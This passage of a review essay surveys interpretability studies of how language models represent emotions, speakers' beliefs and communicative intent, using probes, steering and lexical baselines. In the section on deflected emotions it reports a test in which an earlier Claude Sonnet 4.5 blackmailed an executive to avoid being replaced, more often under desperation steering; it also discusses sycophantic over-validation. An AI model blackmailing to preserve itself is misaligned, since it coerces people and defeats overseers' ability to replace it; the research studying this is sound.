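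The average score for these narratives fell from 0.32 using only the token embeddings, where some scored above 0.5, to 0.04 by layer 10. Later layers therefore corrected some mistakes that vocabulary alone would have caused. But Keeman ran this check on only one small post-trained model. The narratives also contain no human stakes or relationships, so a probe that responded to people in trouble, or just to words about family and work, could pass the check.

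### A closer match

Keeman later expanded the collection to 480 texts, including 192 emotional vignettes with closely matched neutral versions. In one vignette about rage, a man has thrown papers across the floor. His daughter's college fund is empty, and his brother's signature is on six withdrawals. In the neutral version, he has sorted the papers on a table, the fund has grown by four percent, and his brother co-signed the original account. The two versions are almost the same length and have the same characters and most of the same objects.

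This controls for the presence of people, but some words still hint at the emotional situation. The first text has "zero balance" and "withdrawal", and the second has "deposits" and "spreadsheet". Keeman tested the texts with VADER, a lexicon that rates words as pleasant or unpleasant, and it separated the emotional texts from the neutral ones. He points out that the words responsible, such as "death", "died" and "wrong", describe situations and do not name emotions. This fairly supports the claim that the texts contain no emotion words, but it also confirms that their vocabulary helps distinguish emotional texts from neutral ones.

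Keeman also tested a small language model that other researchers had trained to classify emotions. The test statistics he reports correspond to an AUROC of about 0.73 for this classifier at telling emotional texts from neutral ones, and about 0.69 for VADER, which uses a word list. The classifier was thus only slightly better, although it takes context into account. It named the right emotion in 5.2% of the vignettes, compared with 82.5% of texts with emotion words, largely because it labelled most of the vignettes as disgust.

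VADER was no better at identifying the emotion. It rated the typical vignette about amazement as more negative than the typical one about rage. Word lists like VADER's therefore can't explain how probes on larger models told the eight emotions apart in the earlier vignettes. A trained word classifier might still explain it. Keeman doesn't report that baseline, or probes of larger models on the full new collection.

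Surface-matched pairs, like the one about Rosa and the rain, would settle more. For example:

"Ruth's husband has died and Anna's is late home. Ruth lays the table for two."

Swapping the names in the first sentence makes Ruth's action ordinary. If a probe responded at the end only when Ruth is the widow, it would have to be using something the model had inferred about her. The closest existing experiment is the Tylenol prompt, whose two versions differ by a single digit.

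### Replications and failures in open models

Other researchers have found similar arrangements of emotions in models with public weights, most consistently for valence. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) applied much of the Anthropic procedure to two smaller post-trained models. The correlation between the first component and human ratings of valence peaked at 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. These figures are somewhat inflated because they are the highest from many layers. In Gemma the correlation was strong in the early layers and then collapsed, while in Apertus it appeared only in the second half of the model.

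The arousal results have been less reliable. In the two models they measured, Van der Ben and colleagues found peak correlations of 0.17 and 0.21 with stories written by Apertus, and 0.45 and 0.41 with stories written by Gemma. Both models showed the difference, so the stories themselves seem to matter. Hollowell's correlation of 0.67 in base Gemma-2-27B is close to Anthropic's, but it depended on using all 171 emotions. With random sets of 27, the median correlation fell to 0.43, so Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated.

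Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, reports a more basic failure, that opposite emotions did not have opposing directions in any model. Even "loving" and "hostile" had a cosine similarity of at least 0.18. Jeong presents this as a failure of Anthropic's method in small models, but he subtracted the average for neutral texts, while Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average across emotions.

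The choice of baseline can decide whether two emotions look similar or opposite. Suppose that, relative to neutral text, the vectors for "happy" and "sad" are (3, 1) and (3, −1), where the first number reflects something all emotional texts share. Their cosine similarity is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Subtracting their average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in exactly opposite directions.

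Steering worked in all nine models where Jeong tried it, including the base version of GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters. An independent classifier detected the intended change of emotion in 37 of 40 cases. But this was apparently the same classifier that identified the right emotion in only 5.2% of Keeman's vignettes, so it probably relied on emotion words in the steered text.

Two other studies used text written by people. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) found that the arrangement of emotions in Reddit comments matched human ratings of valence and arousal in 36 of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral-7B's 32. However, they used only comments that the model had classified correctly. These were fewer than one in five and may well be the most explicit ones. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck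 (2025) used artificial sentences to find directions that carried over to eight collections of human writing, including German plays and Hindi short stories, but average probe accuracy on that writing was only about 39–47%.

Hollowell's study provides the most direct evidence about emotion words in ordinary text. He ran about 47,000 documents through base Gemma and took the 20 that activated each emotion vector most strongly. Of these 3,420 results, only 148 contained the emotion's name, and the strongest response fell on that name in just nine, so the vectors were clearly not just detecting their own labels. But about half of the vectors peaked on a number, a punctuation mark or another uninformative token, and 16 vectors for kinds of fear mostly responded to the same passages about racing hearts, which, like emotion words, are a telling cue.

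Hollowell also tried Anthropic's 12 prompts that imply an emotion, and the vector for the intended emotion did not rank first on any of them. After he corrected for some vectors scoring high on everything, the intended vector ranked in the top 15 of 171 on all 12 prompts, compared with about one prompt expected by chance. He chose this correction after seeing the first result, so he treats the second as a clue rather than a finding. He also measured at the end of the user's message, where Anthropic's vectors had been less informative about the reply than at the colon after "Assistant". A base model can process that colon too, so another researcher could repeat the test there with the scoring rule fixed in advance.

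## Whose emotion the model is tracking

A customer writes, "Three weeks, and still no sofa," and the shop replies, "I'm sorry about the wait. Let me find out where it is." The customer is angry and the shop employee is calm. To predict what each will write next, a model has to track whose anger it is, because the overall tone of the passage doesn't show which of them is more likely to write something angry.

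Most of the evidence on whose emotion the model is tracking comes from Sofroniew and colleagues, who extracted emotion vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested them on texts involving more than one person.

### The message and the reply

The researchers wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion should differ from the reply's. In one, the user complains that Claude's last response was useless and a waste of time. In another, a user who hasn't slept for over 24 hours cheerfully plans to drive through the night. They measured the vectors at the full stop near the end of the user's message and again at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The correlation between the two sets of values was only 0.11.

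The "loving" vector rose at the colon in all eight cases. The activation of other vectors depended on the message. Excitement in the user's message could carry over to the colon, but when the user criticised Claude, the vectors at the colon indicated calm.

Claude then wrote the first 20 tokens of each reply. Values at the colon had a correlation of 0.87 with the average values across the reply, compared with 0.59 for values at the end of the user's message. The colon therefore reflects the emotion of the coming reply more than that of the message before it. (The three correlations probably come from slightly different sets of measurements. If they all described the same data, the message and the colon together would predict the reply perfectly, which is implausible.)

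Part of this result could come from a surface cue, the label "Assistant", which presumably preceded polite, caring text throughout Claude's post-training. The model could therefore predict that tone after the label without inferring how anyone feels. This would explain the "loving" vector, but not the differences between messages.

### Two people in one passage

Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 16 texts that give two people different emotions and then mention each person again. For example, a woman might be furious while her friend is calm, and the text might later refer to the friend as "her". At that later "her", the "calm" vector is low in the early layers and rises in the later ones, while the vector for the first woman's emotion stays low. Since the passage contains both emotions, its overall mood can't explain why only one vector rises.

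However, these texts name the emotions, so the model could be retrieving the word that went with the friend, as it would retrieve the colour of her coat. The experiment is good evidence that the model connects emotions to people, but not that it can infer what those people feel.

### Present speaker and other speaker

A model might keep a separate record for each character in a conversation, such as one for the user and one for the assistant. To find out, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, with an emotion chosen at random for each. An excited person might talk to a melancholy assistant. For each emotion, they then built four vectors, depending on who had the emotion and whose turns supplied the hidden states:

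| | Measured on the person's turns | Measured on the assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| The person is angry | present speaker's anger | other speaker's anger |
| The assistant is angry | other speaker's anger | present speaker's anger |

The random choice of emotions makes it possible to separate the two speakers. Suppose that the hidden state on a turn is roughly a sum of three parts:

**h** = **m** + **p**(present speaker's emotion) + **o**(other speaker's emotion)

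where **m** is whatever all the dialogues share. Averaging over turns on which the present speaker is angry gives **m** + **p**(angry) plus the average of **o** over all the emotions the other speaker might have. Subtracting the average over all turns removes **m** and the average of **o**, which leaves only what is distinctive about the present speaker's anger. Sorting the same turns by the other speaker's emotion isolates **o** in the same way.

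The two "present speaker" vectors for anger were very similar, as were the two "other speaker" vectors, but the two kinds were nearly at right angles to each other. Claude's representation of anger therefore depends on who is speaking at that point, much as "I" and "you" refer to different people on each turn. If the model recorded only the mood of the passage, all four vectors would be similar, and if it kept a record for each character, the two vectors in each row of the table would match. The original vectors, from stories, were closer to the "present speaker" kind.

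The researchers found no sign of vectors reserved for the human or the assistant. When they relabelled the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", the vectors were very similar, whether they presented the dialogue on its own or as a story that Claude was telling. They infer that Claude uses general mechanisms for tracking characters, largely inherited from pretraining. This is plausible, but they extracted these vectors from a post-trained model, and Hollowell's replication in a base model used vectors from stories.

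The "other speaker" vectors also seem to partly represent how the present speaker might react. The vector for the other speaker's anger is closest to the present speaker's "sorry", "guilty" and "docile" vectors, with cosine similarities of 0.33–0.36. When the researchers added this anger vector to Claude's hidden states after the greeting "Hi, Claude", Claude apologised to a user who had shown no anger. The vector for the other speaker's nervousness produced "Don't worry, I'm here to help." Other results are harder to interpret, and some of the steered text is barely coherent. The vector for a loving speaker made Claude write about missing a woman who had once held it close. The researchers read this as compassion, but it looks at least as much like grief.

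This overlap matters because each "other speaker" vector comes from the present speaker's words. The model that wrote the dialogues may have made the assistant apologise to an angry person even when the instructions called for a cheerful assistant. The "other speaker" vector for anger would then partly represent apologetic text. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that the dialogues may be more convincing where the two emotions go together naturally. Training a bag-of-words classifier to predict the person's emotion from the assistant's turns alone would show how much the wording reveals.

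### An emotion that the speaker doesn't show

All of these vectors track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, rather than one character's emotion through a whole text. In the Tylenol test, for example, activation of the "terrified" vector rose during a message from a user who felt great. People's emotions last longer, so someone who has just had terrible news is still sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

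Sofroniew and colleagues therefore looked for a lasting record of a speaker's emotion. They used five kinds of dialogue, each of which opened with a scenario that stated how the speaker really felt. A logistic probe then had to identify that emotion, out of 15, from hidden states on the speaker's own turns. Guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. On the tenth of the data that they had set aside for testing, the results were:

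| What the speaker does | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 0.713 |
| Hides it behind a different one | 0.760 |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 0.386 |
| Writes a story with a different emotion | 0.760 |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 0.826 |

The probe identified hidden emotions at least as well as expressed ones, which is surprising if it relied on the speaker's manner. But in four of the five conditions, a model wrote both the scenario and the speaker's words in response to the same prompt. After writing that a character is desperate, a model may leave traces of desperation in the lines that follow, even when instructed not to.

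The neutral-topic condition avoids this problem. The researchers attached a newly written scenario to an existing everyday dialogue, so the speaker's words could not reflect the emotion. Accuracy was much lower but still almost six times chance, so some information from the scenario must have reached the later turns, though it might have been only a trace of the word "desperate".

The probe responded very weakly across a large collection of natural documents, and the passages that produced the strongest responses had little discernible emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the artificial dialogues, and they don't claim to have found a lasting emotional state.

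They suggest two reasons why a linear probe could miss such a state even if it exists. The model might represent it in a form that no weighted sum can recover. Or it might not carry the emotion forward at all, and instead use attention to look it up in the earlier text whenever it becomes relevant. A transformer doesn't have to remember the emotion as a person would, because it can access its hidden states for every earlier token in its context.

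### Deflected emotions

The search did turn up a different representation. In one of the dialogues with a hidden emotion, Cameron has lost a promotion to a less experienced colleague and is privately desperate, with medical bills to pay. When a coworker mentions the promotion, Cameron calmly says the colleague will do well in the role. Sofroniew and colleagues used 100 dialogues for each of the 210 pairings of a real emotion with a different displayed one. They averaged the hidden states on the speaker's turns to get a vector for each real emotion.

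On ordinary text, the vectors for unpleasant emotions responded most strongly where someone seemed to be denying or holding back a feeling, as in "I am not angry" or "it's okay". The researchers call this "emotion deflection". These vectors had little in common with the story-based vectors for the same emotions. Removing almost everything that lay within the space of the story vectors left about 80% of each vector's length.

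Steering shows that, for Claude, holding back sadness differs from being less sad. In one prompt, David's grandmother has died and a friend offers to help. Without steering, David says that he feels lost without her. Steering with the vector for deflected sadness makes him say, "I'm fine. I just need to be alone." Steering away from ordinary sadness instead makes him say, "I'm so glad you're here. I'm really excited about this."

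The vector for deflected anger was also active on Claude's own turn when a user insulted Claude and it answered calmly. It was not active when users described injustices, such as a neighbour beating his children, and Claude openly disapproved. However, it was active in response to some very warm messages, which the researchers can't fully explain.

The deflection vectors mostly change how a character talks, and they don't seem to represent an emotion that the character has and conceals. In one test, an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Steering towards ordinary desperation raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, while steering with the deflection vectors had little or no effect. If these vectors represented concealed anger or desperation, steering with them should have changed what the character did.

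Wording could explain some of the results, since "I am not angry" contains the name of the emotion and "it's okay" is a stock phrase. A stricter test would give Cameron's exact lines to someone who never wanted the promotion. If the deflection vector responded only when the speaker was disappointed, it would depend on the mismatch between the situation and the words.

### Whose belief

Beliefs make the distinction between characters easier to test, because a character can believe something that the reader knows to be false. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. A statement about what the pitcher contains follows the story. The researchers tested whether probes on a post-trained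 version of Mistral-7B could detect whether the statement was true and, separately, whether Noor would believe it.

Noor's belief is the better of the two tests. She would accept the statement about oat milk and reject the one about almond milk if she didn't see the swap, and do the reverse if she did. No single word reveals the answer, so a bag-of-words classifier could do no better than chance. Most of Mistral's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, also did no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

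Zhu and colleagues then steered these heads towards the case where the character believes the statement but it is false. Mistral's accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while random directions had no effect. A similar gain in DeepSeek-7B, from 47% to 74%, is less convincing because the model's accuracy on true beliefs fell from 73% to 63%, and the share of stories it got right in both versions barely moved, from 37% to 38%. The steering seems to have changed which answers it tends to give without making it better at distinguishing the two versions.

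*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended the probing to 12 models, including base models. Probes detected the true state with 95% accuracy even in a model with 70 million parameters, perhaps because the true statement usually matches the last thing the story mentions. They detected the character's belief less accurately, at around 80% in the base version of Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B. Post-training raised accuracy by up to 29 points in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model but made little difference in the 70-billion-parameter version. Pretraining alone can therefore produce much of this information in a large enough model.

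The information about characters' beliefs was also fragile. Adding ten random tokens before the statement, or an irrelevant second statement, lowered the probes' accuracy on the character's belief but barely changed their accuracy on the true state. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude from shuffled-label controls that the representations don't come from spurious correlations, but such controls can't rule out that the probes relied on a surface cue.

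Later studies examined how models connect a belief to the character who holds it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, Llama-3-70B-Instruct first identifies the answer as the second drink mentioned, then retrieves the word "coffee".

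The evidence comes from a patching experiment. The researchers ran a second story in which the right answer, "tea", was the first drink mentioned, and copied the hidden state at its final token into the run on the story about Bob and Carla. The model answered "tea" when they copied the state after layer 56, but "beer", which is wrong for both stories, when they copied it between layers 34 and 52. At those earlier layers, the hidden state contained something like "the first drink", which is beer in the story about Bob and Carla.

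This resembles the lookup that Sofroniew and colleagues suggest for emotions, though the information here is fairly simple, since in the basic version of these stories a character's belief is just a record of what that character did. Prakash and colleagues also tested stories that state who can see whom, and found that the model used this information to infer that one character knew what another had done.

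Other results suggest that models needn't mark the stored information as a belief. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studied sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it's red." It found that the tested models store "blue" in a form that doesn't identify it as Anna's belief, and select it only when a question is about Anna.

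Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found attention heads that detect any representation that differs from the current state of the world, such as a person's outdated belief or a photograph taken before someone moved the furniture. They leave open whether models also have mechanisms specific to beliefs.

### What attribution adds

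A model can separate emotional texts from neutral ones using a single word, such as "urn". Assigning the right emotion to each person in a text is stronger evidence that the model isn't relying on surface cues, because two people can exchange places without changing the text's vocabulary, genre or overall mood.

But a model could assign emotions correctly and still get them from emotion words. If it can keep track of out-of-date photographs and who filled which cup, it can presumably attach the word "calm" to the right friend by similar means. The Tylenol prompt tests whether a model can work out an emotional situation from the facts, but it has only one person in it. A text that combined the two tests would name no emotion and give two people different reasons to feel something:

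"Priya and Tom both applied for the post, and Tom got it. They met in the corridor that evening."

If Tom gets a post that Priya also wanted, the model's emotion vectors should differ depending on which of them the text mentions next, and the difference should reverse if Priya gets the post instead. If Priya also tells Tom that he deserved it, the text could be used to test whether the model keeps her disappointment separate from her congratulations.

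## What the speaker wants from the listener

If Priya tells a friend that Tom got the post, she might want sympathy or advice on whether to apply again. Her friend can know exactly how she feels and still offer the wrong one. This kind of communicative intent is about the response a speaker hopes to get, and it can change while the news and the feeling stay the same. An assistant constantly has to deal with it as the listener in a conversation.

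Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages in which someone shares a thing they have made and wants the listener either to recognise it as an achievement or to evaluate it. In one pair, the speaker who wants recognition opens with "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one," and the speaker who wants evaluation opens with "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish." Both messages end with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now."

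Kwon recorded the hidden state just before the model would begin its reply. Both versions end with the same words, so a probe cannot distinguish them by the last word or its neighbours. Any difference in the hidden state must come from information that attention carried forward from the opening.

Even though the endings are identical, the model could have carried forward either a conclusion about what the speaker wants or only a trace of the word "flaws". Kwon's openings use different words, unlike the two versions of the Rosa and the rain example, so the study needed a separate control for vocabulary.

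### Testing on new wording

Kwon wrote eight openings for each intent and combined them with 60 objects to make 120 messages. Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs of openings and tested it on messages that used the eighth, using each pair as the test set once. A bag-of-words classifier tested the same way got 48% right, no better than guessing, because the words that indicated intent in one opening were little help with another.

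In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small post-trained model with 36 layers, the probe's accuracy was 74% at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24. With shuffled labels, it never exceeded 61% at these layers.

The 120 messages contain only 16 different openings, so these percentages are closer to scores out of 16 than out of 120. Coin flips would get all 16 right once in 65,536 attempts, so the result at layer 24 isn't luck. The result at layer 6 is roughly 12 out of 16, which coin flips would equal or beat about 4% of the time.

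Kwon also ran a deliberately leaky version, in which the two intents had distinctive vocabulary and the probe was not tested on new openings. The probe scored 100% at every layer, so perfect accuracy is easy to reach when particular words reveal the intent. The drop to 74% at layer 6 in the stricter version suggests that early layers mostly encode those particular words, while later layers encode something that different wordings have in common.

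The probe might only be detecting whether the message contains a request, since speakers who want an evaluation say "be blunt", whereas those who want recognition just share what they made. In another control, both versions contain a request. The speaker who wants recognition says, for example, "please just celebrate this with me, I really don't want any notes". The probe's best accuracy was still 96–100% in four post-trained models. The bag-of-words classifier's accuracy rose to 69%, because people use recognisably different words to ask for celebration and for criticism.

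The original probe reached 99% in the base versions of both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, while bag-of-words was again at chance. Base models have had no post-training, so post-training can't be the source of the information the probe detects.

The two designs share a theme, although Kwon argues that they share only the speaker's intent. Openings that invite evaluation mention flaws and criticism, while the others mention pride or celebration. The probe may therefore outperform a word counter because the model better represents word meanings, such as the relation between "flaws" and "weak spots". The same may be true for Bollepally and colleagues' descriptions of emotional situations.

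A better baseline would use text embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate network computes to summarise a text's meaning. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the baseline can matter. It used probes to predict what type of event, such as a change in a relationship, would come next in stories written by four models. The probes' average precision (where 1 is perfect) was 0.19–0.28 higher than that of a predictor that used only how common each type was, but only 0.04–0.09 higher than that of the better of two predictors based on text embeddings. For events further ahead, the probes did not reliably beat both embedding predictors.

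An embedding classifier might well sort Kwon's unfamiliar openings correctly. That would show that the task requires only the gist of a sentence. It wouldn't prove that Qwen lacks a representation of intent, since the network that computes the embeddings has also learned from text.

### Wishes that the speaker leaves unstated

People often don't say which response they want. Kwon therefore wrote openings that give only the context. One says the object is a birthday present for the speaker's mother, which is meant to imply a wish for recognition, and another says it is going into the speaker's portfolio, which is meant to imply a wish for scrutiny. Probes distinguished the two intents with 87–95% accuracy across six post-trained models, compared with 65% for bag-of-words.

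Kwon assigned these labels and doesn't report asking other people whether they read the messages the same way. Someone who has built a birdhouse for their mother, for example, may want to hear that the roof leaks before they wrap it. The probe shows that models separate two kinds of context, but we can conclude that they separate them by what the speaker wants only if the labels are right.

A present is also a warmer subject than a portfolio, so the probe could be detecting warmth. To test this, Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for each intent, trained a probe on the warm ones, and tested it on the neutral ones. The training messages were equally warm for both intents, so warmth couldn't help the probe tell them apart. Its accuracy on the neutral messages was 83% in Qwen-3B but only 63% in Llama-8B, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on neutral messages and testing on warm ones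 gave 75–80% accuracy.

The probe therefore detects something besides warmth, but much of what it uses doesn't carry over from one kind of message to the other, at least in Llama. Kwon also reports that the directions for intent and warmth are nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities of 0.08–0.16. This is weak evidence that the probe detects more than warmth, because Yao and colleagues' two probes for rhetorical questions also pointed in quite different directions, although both were trained on labels for the same property.

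The study also includes speakers who describe a difficulty without saying whether they want the listener to hear them out or help solve it. Probes scored 71–86% across the six models, compared with 57% for bag-of-words. This result is cleaner than the one for presents and portfolios because vocabulary alone is less predictive of what the speaker wants, though the probes are also less accurate.

Nearly all of these messages come from templates, but Kwon also wrote 23 freer ones, such as "six months sober today, wanted to tell someone". A probe trained only on the birdhouse templates classified all 23 correctly. Kwon treats this as a quick test for a flaw in the templates, not as evidence about real users. That seems right, because Kwon wrote the messages, chose the labels and built the probe.

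### Representing a wish and acting on it

A model can represent what a speaker wants and still respond in the wrong way. Kwon took the 60 messages in which the speaker asks for recognition and counted a reply as respecting that wish if it didn't offer feedback. Qwen-3B's replies respected it 65% of the time, although the probe had identified the intent every time. In the other replies, the model offered suggestions or asked to see the work so that it could comment. Three raters, including Kwon, judged a sample of replies without knowing which came from a steered model, and their majority verdict put the figure at 71%.

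Kwon's probe reads the model's state just before the reply. In Claude, the state at that point reflected the coming reply more than the user's message, so the probe might have been detecting whether the model was about to congratulate the speaker or offer feedback. If so, it should have misclassified the messages that drew feedback the speaker didn't want. It classified them correctly, so the state must contain information about the message that the reply doesn't reveal.

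Kwon then steered the model with a vector along the probe's direction, *c* times as long as the average hidden state at that layer. At layer 30 of Qwen-3B, replies met the wish for recognition 82% of the time with *c* = 0.5 and 98% with *c* = 1. At *c* = 1.5, the text started to become incoherent.

Only three of the six models had much of a gap to close:

| Model | Wish respected by default | With steering |
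|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The probe reached 100% in all six models, so they differ in how they use the information. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since the smaller Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral-7B do better than Qwen2.5-14B. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters respected the wish 78% of the time.

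The speaker's intent clearly influenced the models' default replies, so Kwon overstates the case in describing it as "discarded". Llama offered feedback on 43% of messages in which the speaker wanted recognition and 68% of those in which the speaker asked for an evaluation. For the two smaller Qwen models, the figures were 35–40% and 77–80%. The models' general tendency to offer feedback often led them to give it to speakers who wanted recognition.

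An explicit instruction in the prompt worked about as well as steering, raising Qwen-3B's rate from 65% to 93%. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%, perhaps because it made the model more helpful.

Comparing a probe with a model's output can also exaggerate the gap between them. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen2.5-7B distinguished hazardous from harmless medical cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards, and describes the difference as 53 percentage points. But AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases, without setting a cut-off, whereas each written answer either flags a hazard or doesn't. A model that ranked every case perfectly but mentioned only extreme dangers would also miss many hazards. The probe also had the advantage of training on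 labelled examples of the distinction being tested.

### What the steering shows

At *c* = 1, the added vector is even longer, in relative terms, than the one Du and colleagues used to change tone, so here too steering may not recreate the model's normal state.

The control with random directions suggests that this is a real concern. On 24 messages, steering Qwen-3B towards evaluation produced feedback in 17 replies and steering it towards recognition produced feedback in 3, a difference of 14. None of 48 random directions of the same length matched this (*p* = 0.02), but one produced a difference of 13. In Qwen-7B, the learned direction produced a difference of 16 and the best random one 15. At this strength, steering in almost any direction can change how often the model offers feedback, and the learned direction has only a somewhat larger effect than the best random one.

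The improvement may also be brief. The percentages in the table come from replies of at most 40 tokens, or about two sentences. When Kwon let Qwen-3B write up to 100 tokens, 17 of the 24 replies steered towards recognition contained feedback, compared with 3 at the shorter length. The model congratulated the speaker and then offered suggestions. The effect lasted longer in Qwen-7B, whose steered replies remained just as different from each other after Kwon removed the first sentence of each.

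Steering towards recognition also made models less likely to give criticism that the speaker had asked for. When the message included "be blunt", the share of replies that offered feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% in the other. In Llama it fell only from 68% to 42%.

Steering along this direction may simply suppress feedback. Kwon's interpretation is that it changes the model's representation of what the speaker wants, which then overrides the words of the request. The result fits both readings, because a model that represented the speaker as wanting recognition would also withhold criticism. Kwon also cites the fact that the intent direction is almost perpendicular to a direction for offering feedback, but a low cosine can't settle whether two directions capture different properties.

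A more telling experiment would have the model write the speaker's next message after the speaker shares the birdhouse and receives a list of its faults. The speaker should sound deflated if they wanted recognition and thank the listener if they wanted an evaluation. If steering the model while it reads the original message changed this reaction, the steering would have altered more than the model's habit of giving advice.

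The steering also may not act on the same information that the probe reads. The probe was already perfect at layer 24, but steering there left Qwen-3B at 67%, almost the same as its default. Kwon found the successful direction at a later layer, after trying many. Kwon takes this to mean that the model represents the intent first and uses it several layers later, but acknowledges that the same pattern may be common for information that models use normally.

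A good probe can rely largely on information that the model makes little use of. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true-or-false probe on Gemma-2-9B into smaller features and found that the features the probe relied on overlapped by only about 12% with those that most affected the model's answers. Removing features in both sets changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

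The steering failed for the contrast between hearing someone out and helping them. It reduced unsolicited solutions, but random directions did so just as well. In Qwen-3B, the learned direction produced a difference of 6 replies and the best random one produced 19. Kwon reports a null result and claims only that the models represent the distinction. In an easier version, the speaker says outright that they want to vent or want solutions. Qwen-3B did show the original pattern in this version, and steering raised the rate of respecting the wish to vent from 70% to 98%, but a bag-of-words classifier could already identify the intent 79% of the time.

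### Assumptions about real users

Nobody else appears to have repeated the birdhouse experiment. The closest independent work is *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied messages that people had written for their own purposes, including requests for personal advice and Reddit posts asking whether the writer was in the wrong. They asked models to rate from 0 to 1 how much each writer was seeking validation, emotional support, information and so on, then trained probes to predict these ratings from the hidden states of two Llama models.

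The probes distinguished high scores from low ones with an AUROC of 0.81–0.85 in the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.72–0.81 in the 8-billion-parameter one. These figures average the results within each dataset, so the probes weren't just detecting which dataset a message came from. Steering along the directions for emotional support and similar wishes made the replies more validating, while steering towards a wish for information made them less validating.

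This evidence that models represent what people want has two weaknesses. The scores are the models' own guesses, which agreed only moderately with human readers (an AUROC of about 0.72 for the largest models). The probes were also given the average of the hidden states across the whole message, so they could use any telling word in it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their directions may capture linguistic features that accompany an assumption.

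They also found that the models tended to assume people wanted reassurance when many would have preferred an honest assessment, which is the opposite of Kwon's mistake. We would expect both mistakes from a model that responds to each kind of message in a fixed way, such as comforting people who describe a quarrel and offering tips to people who describe a project.

What a speaker wants can depend on who is listening, even when the words are the same. Cheng and colleagues showed people statements that indirectly ask for validation. When the statement was addressed to another person, 94% of responses said the writer mainly wanted reassurance or comfort. When people imagined saying it to an AI system, the figure was 58%. The researchers suggest that models learn the human pattern from conversations between people and don't adjust it for an AI listener. But the first question asked what the writer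 was seeking, while the second asked what kind of support participants would expect, and people may want just as much comfort from an AI system but expect less.

In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) measured the behaviour in 18 models, including much larger ones than Kwon's. In 35 of their scenarios, a distressed user wants only empathy, and the mistake is to start solving the problem. The seven strongest models made this mistake in 8.2% of replies on average, with rates ranging from zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 22.9% for DeepSeek-V3. Mistral 7B had the highest rate of all the models, 41.9%. The Mistral model in Kwon's study usually respected a wish for recognition, so a model that respects one kind of wish evidently won't always respect another.

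In other scenarios the user is distressed but also needs practical help, and the mistake is to offer only comfort. Llama 3 8B did this 53.8% of the time, and the strongest models did it less than 1% of the time. These results show that the behaviour Kwon describes extends beyond small models, though in a milder form. Ariel and Laban looked only at the replies, so their results can't show whether a model that gets it wrong has failed to infer what the user wanted or has inferred it and responded badly.

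### Inferring a mental state and using it

A similar gap appears when models answer questions about other people. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,147 two-sentence stories, written with the help of language models and checked by people. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the till. Models then choose between two answers to each of three questions: whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

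| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.8% | 22.1% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Many of these scores are well below the 50% that guessing would give, because the models often answer as if Mary knew what the reader knows. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When told to think step by step, it discussed the danger of snakes at length but didn't address how the neighbour could know about this one.

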